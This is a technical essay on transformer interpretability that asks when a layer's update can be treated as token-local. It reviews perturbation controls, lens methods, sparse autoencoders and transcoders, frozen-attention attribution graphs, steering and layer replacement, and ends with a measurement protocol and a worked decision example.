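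Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, construct a control without assuming anything about the distribution of states, by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired real states and rescaling the result. Sensitivity, measured by the KL divergence of the response, varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions, so one or two random directions per token are too few.

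A control can also remove part of the original state by accident. Moving a state $h'$ towards another state $x$ uses the direction $x-h'$, which includes $-h'$ and so partly erases $h'$. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions changed the output more than directions without that component.

Yoo's remainders may have the same problem, because they include any part of the incoming state that a rank-64 map discards. Some of the effect on the output would then come from deleting that part rather than from anything the layer computed.

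A useful fourth perturbation is the remainder of a different token, rescaled to length $\rho$. If it does as much damage as the perturbed token's own remainder, then remainders in general point in sensitive directions, and the damage doesn't come from losing information specific to the perturbed token.

Matching at one length isn't enough either, because two directions can have the same effect at one length and very different effects at another. Lee and Heimersheim saw KL stay low for short perturbations and then rise roughly in proportion to length, so the formula with $\rho^2$ eventually fails.

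### Scaling the parallel and perpendicular parts separately

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, took a different approach. They split each update into a part along the incoming state and a part at right angles to it:

$$\Delta_\parallel=\frac{\Delta\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h,\qquad \Delta_\perp=\Delta-\Delta_\parallel$$

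They then replaced the update with $s_\parallel\Delta_\parallel+s_\perp\Delta_\perp$. Setting both numbers to 1 leaves the update unchanged, and setting one to 0 removes the corresponding part. They did this for the attention and MLP outputs, each time using the state just before the model adds the output.

They also edited attention before its output matrix, where they used the token's own value vector $v_i$ as the reference. Attention's result there is the token's own message $\alpha_{ii}v_i$ plus the contribution of earlier tokens, $c_i=\sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$. In the main version of this edit, they kept the own message and scaled only the two parts of $c_i$:

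$$\tilde y_i=\alpha_{ii}v_i+s_\parallel c_{i\parallel}+s_\perp c_{i\perp}$$

In Qwen3-1.7B, with the edit applied at every layer, even small changes to the perpendicular part raised perplexity steeply. Removing it raised perplexity by tens of thousands for attention and by millions for the MLP. The parallel part mattered much less. Scaling the parallel part of $c_i$ by a factor between 0 and 1 changed perplexity by less than one point, and tripling it changed perplexity by at most 1.3. Perplexity was most sensitive to the MLP's parallel part of the three, and rose quickly when its scale left the range from 0 to 1.

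The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks after removing different parallel parts at all layers:

| What the edit removes | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.61 | 73.42 |
| Part of $c_i$ along $v_i$, own message kept | 60.10 | 73.31 |
| Everything along $v_i$, including the own message | 53.41 | 63.42 |
| Part of attention's output along the hidden state | 59.16 | 70.70 |

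Most of the damage from removing everything along $v_i$ therefore comes from losing the token's own message. Removing other tokens' contributions along $v_i$ seems to do little harm on these benchmarks.

The parallel part of $c_i$ matters more in long texts. On a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks, Llama-3.2-3B scored 86.9% at 4,000 tokens and 79.3% at 12,000. Removing the parallel part reduced these scores to 75.6% and 62.0%, even with the token's own message intact. Halving it instead lowered the original scores by only 0.2 and 2.4 points. He et al. call these contributions "functionally redundant", but this holds only for the shorter tasks.

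They also trained models from scratch with everything along $v_i$ removed, which is essentially Zhai's Exclusive Self Attention. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 59.2% at 1.4 billion parameters and from 60.2% to 61.7% at 2.7 billion. Removing the part along the hidden state gave smaller gains of 0.3 and 0.7 points.

This same edit lowered the trained Qwen3-1.7B's score by about 8 points. A trained model can evidently depend on a component that it would have done better without, so damage from removing a component doesn't prove that the component was needed.

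### Whether length explains the asymmetry

The scaling experiments don't match the lengths of the two edits. In Qwen3-0.6B, the part of attention's output along the hidden state held 9.3% of the squared length, and the perpendicular part held the other 90.7%. Removing the perpendicular part is therefore a much larger edit, and it would cause about ten times the KL even if the model were equally sensitive in all directions.

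The size of an edit probably doesn't fully explain its effect on accuracy. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part of $c_i$ changed attention's output by 49% of its length, while removing the part along the hidden state changed it by 25%. Yet the larger edit did less harm to the benchmark averages of the two bigger models. This evidence is only suggestive, because the lengths and accuracies come from different models.

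Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, did match lengths, though they perturbed whole states instead of parts of an update. They either changed a state's length or turned it in a random direction, moving it the same distance $\delta$ each time. They did this at every position in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, where states are typically 15 to 25 long. The table shows the increase in loss:

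| Distance moved | Length changed | Direction changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

So in Pythia, the direction of the removed part matters even when its length is the same. Normalisation explains part of this, because the next layer normalises the state and so responds mainly to changes in its direction. Suppose a state has length 1 and the update adds 0.1 along it and 0.3 at right angles. Removing the parallel part turns the next state by 1.4 degrees, while shortening the perpendicular part by the same 0.1 turns it by about 5 degrees.

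The explanation is incomplete, because at small distances in TinyLlama-1.1B, changing the length did about five times as much damage as changing the direction. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the cause may be RMSNorm, the normalisation TinyLlama uses. But RMSNorm discards length too, and the Qwen3 models also use it, although parallel edits did little damage in them.

Using a different output measure can also reverse the result. At a distance of 5, changing the length reduced Pythia-410M's accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing the direction reduced it only to 87.9%. A part of the state that hardly affects average loss may still matter for a particular task.

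### Parallel to the state is not the same as tokenwise

It is tempting to combine the two studies into one story, in which layers mostly move states along a dominant but dispensable direction and do the important work at right angles to it. However, He and colleagues measure direction relative to the incoming state (or the token's value vector), while Yoo measures it relative to the update that a fitted map predicts. An update can be parallel by one standard and not by the other:

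| What the layer does | Relative to the incoming state | Relative to the tokenwise map |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every state | Parallel | Tokenwise update |
| Adds the same vector, at right angles to the states | Perpendicular | Tokenwise update |
| Lengthens or shortens the state, depending on an unpredictable earlier word | Parallel | Remainder |
| Copies in a perpendicular vector from an unpredictable earlier word | Perpendicular | Remainder |

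Most of a typical tokenwise update is probably perpendicular to the state. If 9.3% of a full update's squared length lies along the state, the angle between the update and the state is about 72 degrees. A tokenwise update with a cosine of 0.97 to the full update is within about 14 degrees of it, and so at least 58 degrees from the state. At least 72% of the tokenwise update's squared length is therefore perpendicular to the state. This example combines figures from different models, but it shows that removing the perpendicular part would remove most of both the tokenwise update and the remainder. The damage from perpendicular edits is therefore no evidence that the remainder is the important part.

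An analysis of compressed models by He and colleagues comes closer to Yoo's direction, using the original model's own update as the reference. They compressed Qwen3-4B in four ways and measured the resulting error in attention's output. The error perpendicular to the original update ranked the four versions correctly by quality, while the parallel error didn't.

The length of the error may again explain this apparent support for Yoo. The perpendicular error was 87.5% to 98% as long as the total error, and the correlation between the two across layers was at least 0.97, so the total error would probably have ranked the versions just as well.

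Together, the two studies suggest that equally long parts of an update can affect the output very differently, and that the part along the incoming state is often the easiest to change without harm. Neither study shows that the output depends more on the remainder than on an equally long part of the tokenwise update.

### Why layers and positions need separate results

The same edit can have very different effects at different depths. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested 72 cases, moving states the same distance towards the state from a clean run at each of six layers. The average improvement in the output margin ranged from 0.023 at layer 40 to 0.465 at layer 54. Pooling tokens from such layers can create or hide a correlation between error and KL, even if length has the same effect within each layer.

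Replacement at an early layer may do more damage because the map is worse there or because more layers follow and can amplify the error. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) found that replacing states with an autoencoder's reconstruction caused a KL divergence of 12.05 bits at layer 4 and 1.11 bits at layer 30. To separate the two causes, it compared the divergence after little further computation, which reflects the local error, with how much the divergence grew after more computation.

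Relative error also predicts damage to the output poorly when a few coordinates dominate the state. Salfati projected GPT-2's states in the middle blocks onto their 256 leading principal components, which kept about 99.9% of the variance. The error was about 3% of the typical deviation from the mean state, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145.

The result also depends on how many positions the test edits. If it replaces the state at one position, later layers can still recover missing information from the intact states at earlier positions. If it replaces the states at all positions, later layers have no intact states to draw on, and errors from other positions reach the token through attention. The two tests are equivalent only in the last layer, because no later layer reads across positions.

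An edit's effect may also appear only after several tokens. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) removed the direction of the predicted token, ranked the remaining directions by variance, and perturbed two groups of them. Perturbing the highest-variance group changed the generated text immediately, while perturbing the next group changed it only several tokens later. Measuring KL only at the next token would miss much of this delayed effect.

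Finally, the effect of changing several layers can't be inferred from the effect of changing each one alone. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing any one of three layers from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1% to 6.5%. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 18% expected if the individual increases compounded. Salfati found that the share of the update explained by linear maps fell from 0.94 to 0.60 as replacements accumulated over five blocks.

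### A protocol

1. Fit $T$ to the update on separate documents, and choose the test tokens before looking at their KL.
2. At one layer and one position, replace $h'$ with $T(h)$. Record the KL at that position and, separately, at later positions. Don't average in positions that the edit can't affect.
3. At the same token, apply perturbations of length $\|r\|$ along the tokenwise update, along another token's remainder, and along at least 20 differences between real states from other texts. Include evenly chosen random directions only as a secondary control.
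4. Add and subtract each vector, and repeat at a quarter, half and twice the length. Check the actual length after any rounding.
5. Also perturb along and at right angles to $h'$. This shows whether an apparent effect of the remainder is really an effect of turning the state.
6. For each layer, report the median ratio of the remainder's KL to that of each control, with an interval computed by resampling whole documents. Give the correlation between error and KL within the layer, next to any pooled figure.
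7. Remove the whole update and the tokenwise update in turn. These show how much the output depends on the layer at all, and whether a small KL means a good map or an unimportant layer.
8. Repeat with every position replaced, still at one layer. Use the loss on real text and at least one task that needs distant context alongside KL.
9. Only then replace several layers together, adding one at a time. Report results both with the original maps and with maps refitted to the states they now receive, and compare the total with the sum of the single-layer effects.

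## Deciding when a layer may be treated as token-local

Whether a layer may be treated as token-local depends on what a researcher wants to do with it, because a layer can pass one test of token-locality and fail another. Some common uses don't require locality, while others require every remaining layer of the model to be token-local.

| Use | What has to be token-local | Test | Sign of failure |
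|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | All remaining layers together, by prediction, with no correction to the state | Agreement with the final prediction on new text | Unrelated tokens |
| Tuned lens | The same, after one fitted linear correction | Agreement beyond a lens that sees only the embedding, then edits to the state | Plausible predictions that the model doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing, unless the feature labels describe the token alone (by identity) | The same token in different contexts | A feature that switches on and off with context |
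| Transcoder for an MLP | The MLP, by computation (always true) | The model's output with the transcoder in place | Wrong predictions despite small errors |
| Attribution graph with frozen attention | The MLPs, by computation. Attention may move information, but its weights must not decide the answer | The same edit with attention running normally | An edge from the answer to the output that doesn't explain the choice |
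| Steering | Nothing in general, but later layers must respond predictably | Several strengths, with controls of equal length | An effect that vanishes or reverses at another strength |
| Replacing a layer with a tokenwise map | That layer, by prediction | KL, loss and tasks that need distant context | Damage concentrated where the text refers back |
| Removing a layer | Nothing, but the output must not need its update | The same | The same |

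### Reading predictions from intermediate states

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to an intermediate state. A tuned lens first corrects the state with a fitted matrix and a constant vector:

$$\tilde h=(I+A)\,h+b$$

$A$ and $b$ are trained so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one. A tuned lens is therefore a tokenwise map that approximates all the remaining layers. The logit lens is its identity baseline, with $A$ and $b$ set to zero.

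Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The logit lens ranked the token the model eventually chose first at about 1% of positions in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3% to 10% in the middle layers, and 30% to 50% in the last fifth. The trained lens ranked that token first at about 20% to 33% of positions at layer 1, depending on the model, and reached about 56% in the middle layers.

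Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the prediction is present from the earliest layers in a form the logit lens can't decode. But some of the early score may simply reflect how easy many tokens are to guess from the one before. A lens trained on 226 million tokens can learn such regularities whether or not the model uses them at that layer. A lens fitted to the token embeddings alone would show how much of the score these regularities explain.

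Failures of the logit lens are usually easy to see. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to Gemma-2-2B on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. At layer 11, the state at the word "into" decoded to "AddTagHelper", a programming term. A tuned lens rarely produces such nonsense because its training rewards plausible predictions, so its failures are harder to notice. Researchers can check a tuned lens by editing the state to change the lens's prediction, then seeing whether the model's output changes in the same way.

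The same checks apply to newer lenses. *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, announced an improved "Jacobian lens" in October and an "ICA lens" in November.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a state from that same state, so the reconstruction requires no assumption about how the layer computed the state. Whether the layer is token-local matters only when a researcher interprets a feature as describing the token at that position.

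*VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders whose features stay close to token embeddings, and named each feature after the nearest token. In GPT-2 small, 89% to 94% of features in layers 0 to 10 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with some token embedding, and the reconstructions were about as good as a standard autoencoder's. In Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% of features met this threshold at the first layer, but few features aligned well at the last.

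These figures are weak evidence that early states mostly encode which token is present, because the training objective rewards alignment and GPT-2's autoencoder, with 50,257 features for only 768 dimensions, has a lot of freedom to satisfy it. When Zhang and colleagues required the features to be the token embeddings, reconstruction got worse. One can test whether a feature's token name is accurate by keeping the token fixed, changing its context and checking whether the feature's activation changes.

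A transcoder predicts a component's output, usually an MLP's, from a small number of active features, rather than reconstructing a state. Since an MLP processes each position separately, a transcoder that works on one position at a time needs no input from other positions, and all of its error comes from the approximation.

That error can still be serious. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% in an 18-layer model and 21.7% in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model and left attention running normally, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model answered correctly but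 with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

Using the MLP's own neurons would avoid this approximation error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they compared different methods and discarded neurons with low activations.

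A transcoder for a whole layer, including attention, is a tokenwise map if it reads only one position, and it then requires the layer to be local by prediction. Multitoken transcoders avoid this requirement. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describes them as reading the residual stream over the full context, with each feature having its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried them in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* but chose autoencoders on the residual stream instead, because the transcoders' errors accumulated from layer to layer.

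### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoder features and add error terms that make every activation match the original model. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear.

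Freezing attention patterns does not make an attention layer token-local, because heads still carry information between positions. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why a head attends where it does. If the state at another position changes, the graph includes the change in what the head reads from there, but not in how much it reads.

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". In one example, the prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show why the model chose that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies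 1945 as the right year.

Graph-quality scores don't detect this problem. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, features rather than error terms accounted for 0.80 of the important inputs, and a stricter score that rewards complete explanations was 0.61. Both scores measure how well the transcoders replace the MLPs, so a graph could score perfectly and still omit the reason for the answer.

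Kamath and colleagues added the missing part by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's score is a product of two states, so if each state is a sum of features with activations $f$ and directions $v$, then

$$h_i^\top W_{QK}h_j=\sum_{a,b}f_a^{(i)}f_b^{(j)}\;v_a^\top W_{QK}v_b$$

apart from bias and error terms. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads at the second "Aunt" seemed to look both for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from these heads' score calculation stopped the model from repeating the name, and it predicted common names for aunts instead. This method still explains only the individual scores, not the competition between positions in the softmax.

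The experiment also shows that freezing attention can change a test's result. Kamath and colleagues had to edit about 3% to 10% of all heads to get the effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that later heads compensate for the edited ones when their attention isn't frozen. Tests of a graph should therefore let attention respond normally.

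An edge between neighbouring layers is more trustworthy than a claim about the whole path from input to output. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in the original model and in the frozen version, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Freezing attention is still common in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes it in language models, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does so in an image generator. *ADAG* (2026) blocks gradients through the queries and keys, which also leaves out effects that pass through the attention weights. The ACC++ method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead traces what causes heads to attend to particular tokens, and it needs only one run of the original model.

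### Steering by adding a vector

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the state after layer $q$. Writing $\Delta'_\ell$ for the updates of later layers after the edit, the final state becomes

$$h'_L=h_L+v+\sum_{\ell>q}\big(\Delta'_\ell-\Delta_\ell\big)$$

The last term matters because the later updates change nonlinearly, even though the final state is a sum of what all the layers wrote. Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* attributes this nonlinearity mainly to the MLPs and normalisation steps, although attention may also read different information from other tokens.

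Hewitt adds that the final state of any layered network can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs. In a network without residual connections, the last layer has a weight of one and the rest have a weight of zero. Being able to write the final state as a sum therefore doesn't show that an added vector will have a predictable effect.

Additive edits often work in practice. Hewitt accepts this and suggests that residual connections may make it easier to learn functions that pass added information along. But success with one vector at one layer doesn't guarantee success with other vectors or at other layers.

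Haim and McNamee tested additive edits at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their 144 prompts ask which month comes a given number of months after another. To change the starting month, they edited the state at that month's token by adding the difference between the average states for two months. To change the answer directly, they edited the state at the final token by adding the difference between the average final-token states for two answers. Edits to the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and edits at the final token worked mainly in the last third.

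An edit to the starting month can affect the answer only if a later layer reads from that position. So these edits work because later layers are not token-local, and modelling those layers with tokenwise maps would wrongly predict that the edits have no effect.

Haim and McNamee also tried changing only the direction of the state, or only its length. Changing the direction worked at the final token in late layers but failed at the input tokens in every layer. Changing the length failed everywhere. So the additive edit to the starting month depended on more than the direction of the average state. The results come from a single task, and the vectors came from the same prompts they were used to edit, so other tasks may behave differently.

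Knowing which later components respond to each direction may help researchers choose a direction in advance. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary evidence that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

### Replacing layers, and why small mixing adds up

Replacing one layer with a tokenwise map can work well, but replacing all of them cannot, however accurate each map was on its own. If every layer acts on each token separately, so does the whole model. Its prediction after "Aunt" can then depend only on that token and perhaps its position, not on whether the text mentioned Sally. The individual maps were accurate because earlier attention layers had already written context into the states, and replacing those layers removes that context.

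A small amount of mixing in every layer has a similar implication. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues measured a context-mixing ratio of 18.8%, so the token's own part made up 81.2% of the combined length. If each of the 12 layers kept 81.2% of what was at the position before, the share that had never come from another token would be

$$0.812^{12}\approx0.08$$

This product is crude because it assumes that the ratio is the same for every layer and token, that the MLPs don't change the proportions, and that no information arriving from other tokens originally came from this one. The last assumption may not hold in BERT, where attention runs in both directions and some of a token's own information can return to it through its neighbours.

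The product also treats lengths as shares that add up, which is correct only if the own-token and context parts point in the same direction. If they were at right angles in every layer, each layer would keep

$$\frac{0.812^2}{0.812^2+0.188^2}\approx0.949$$

of the squared length, and about 53% would remain after 12 layers. Variation between tokens matters too. If half the tokens had a ratio of 5% in every layer and the other half 32.6%, the average ratio would still be 18.8%, but the simple product would leave an average own-token share of 27% instead of 8%.

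The 8% figure could therefore be several times too low. But even at 53%, almost half of the squared length comes from other tokens, although each layer on its own looks mostly local.

A layer that can be removed without reducing a model's performance is not necessarily token-local. Its update was unnecessary for that test, but may still have consisted entirely of information from other tokens.

### How the answer changes with depth

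Several 2026 studies find that models first gather context and later turn it into a prediction, but the studies place the change at different depths. Haim and McNamee's steering results put it about two thirds of the way through the model. Lys and colleagues decoded the states of Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 text sequences and found that the states switched from resembling the current token to resembling the next one around layer 17 of 26. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the switch came at other depths, and even within one text some tokens switched earlier than others.

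Lombardo and colleagues divide the process into three phases, based on changes in the directions their trained lenses rely on most. On average, these phases covered 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. They interpret the first as collecting candidates for the next token, the second as choosing between them, and the third as putting the chosen candidate in a form the output matrix can use. The evidence for these interpretations is correlational, because the researchers didn't test them by editing the states.

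In a 32-layer model, those averages would put the last phase at about layers 26 to 32, while Haim and McNamee's final-token edits would start to work around layer 22. If both hold for the same model, then between about layers 22 and 26 a researcher can steer the prediction but can't yet read it reliably with the logit lens.

Depth also affects the other uses. Naming features after the current token is most plausible in early layers. Edits to input tokens need to come before the model has finished gathering context. In the last phase, MLP updates were longer than attention updates in all eight models, so a larger part of what those layers write comes from a component that reads only one position. However, the MLP's input still contains what attention has just added. Total updates also grew up to tenfold, so attention's contribution may not have shrunk in absolute terms.

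Tokenwise replacement needs the most care in middle layers. Yoo found that these layers often had larger remainders and a weaker relation between error and KL. Middle layers also make up a larger share of deeper models. In both families that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the middle phase grew in proportion to depth while the other two grew little, so percentages from a small model shouldn't be applied directly to a large one.

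### A worked decision

Consider a constructed example, layer 16 of a 32-layer serial transformer. A team wants to replace it with a cheap linear map in a model that scores short web texts. The team also wants to explain how the model recalls names from earlier in a text, and hopes to simplify the explanation by treating this layer as token-local. It decides beforehand to accept the replacement if perplexity rises by at most 1%. On new documents, it measures the following:

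| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Relative error of the identity map | 0.40 |
| Relative error with a constant update | 0.37 |
| Relative error of the fitted linear map | 0.16 |
| Variance of the update across arbitrary contexts, state fixed | 45% of its squared length |
| The same, with contexts that lead to nearly the same state | 10% of its squared length |
| KL after skipping the layer at one position | 0.040 |
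| KL after using the map at one position | 0.006 |
| Increase in loss with the map at every position | 0.008 |

The remainder is $0.16/0.40=0.4$ times as long as the update, so the map explains $1-0.4^2=84\%$ of the squared length. A constant update explains only 14%, so much of the map's fit comes from using the individual states.

About 10 percentage points of the remaining 16% come from context that can't be inferred from the state at the precision of the matched pairs, so the cross-token share of the remainder is about 63%. Even a perfect tokenwise map of that precision would have a relative error of $0.40\times\sqrt{0.10}\approx0.13$, so a more flexible map would help little.

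The map causes 15% as much KL divergence as skipping the layer, and 16% as much squared error. Per unit of squared error, the output is therefore about as sensitive to the part of the update that the map misses as to the full update, so there is no sign that the map loses anything especially important on average.

A loss increase of 0.008 raises perplexity by about 0.8%, which is within the limit, so the team can use the map for scoring short web texts. This decision covers only layer 16. If the team also replaces layer 17, it needs to measure the loss with both layers replaced.

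The same layer can't be treated as token-local in an explanation of how the model recalls names. Changing the context while holding the state fixed produces variance equal to 45% of the update's squared length, so the layer uses a lot of information from other tokens, even though the map can usually predict the result.

The small average increase in loss doesn't rule out serious damage to name recall. If only one position in 100 requires an earlier name, an increase of 0.5 in the loss there adds only 0.005 to the average. When the team tests 500 prompts that end just before a repeated name, the replacement lowers accuracy from 92% to 64%. To explain the model's answers to these prompts, the team has to keep the layer's attention and find out why the heads attend to the earlier name. It should also reconsider the replacement if the web texts turn out to include contracts that repeatedly refer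 to named parties.
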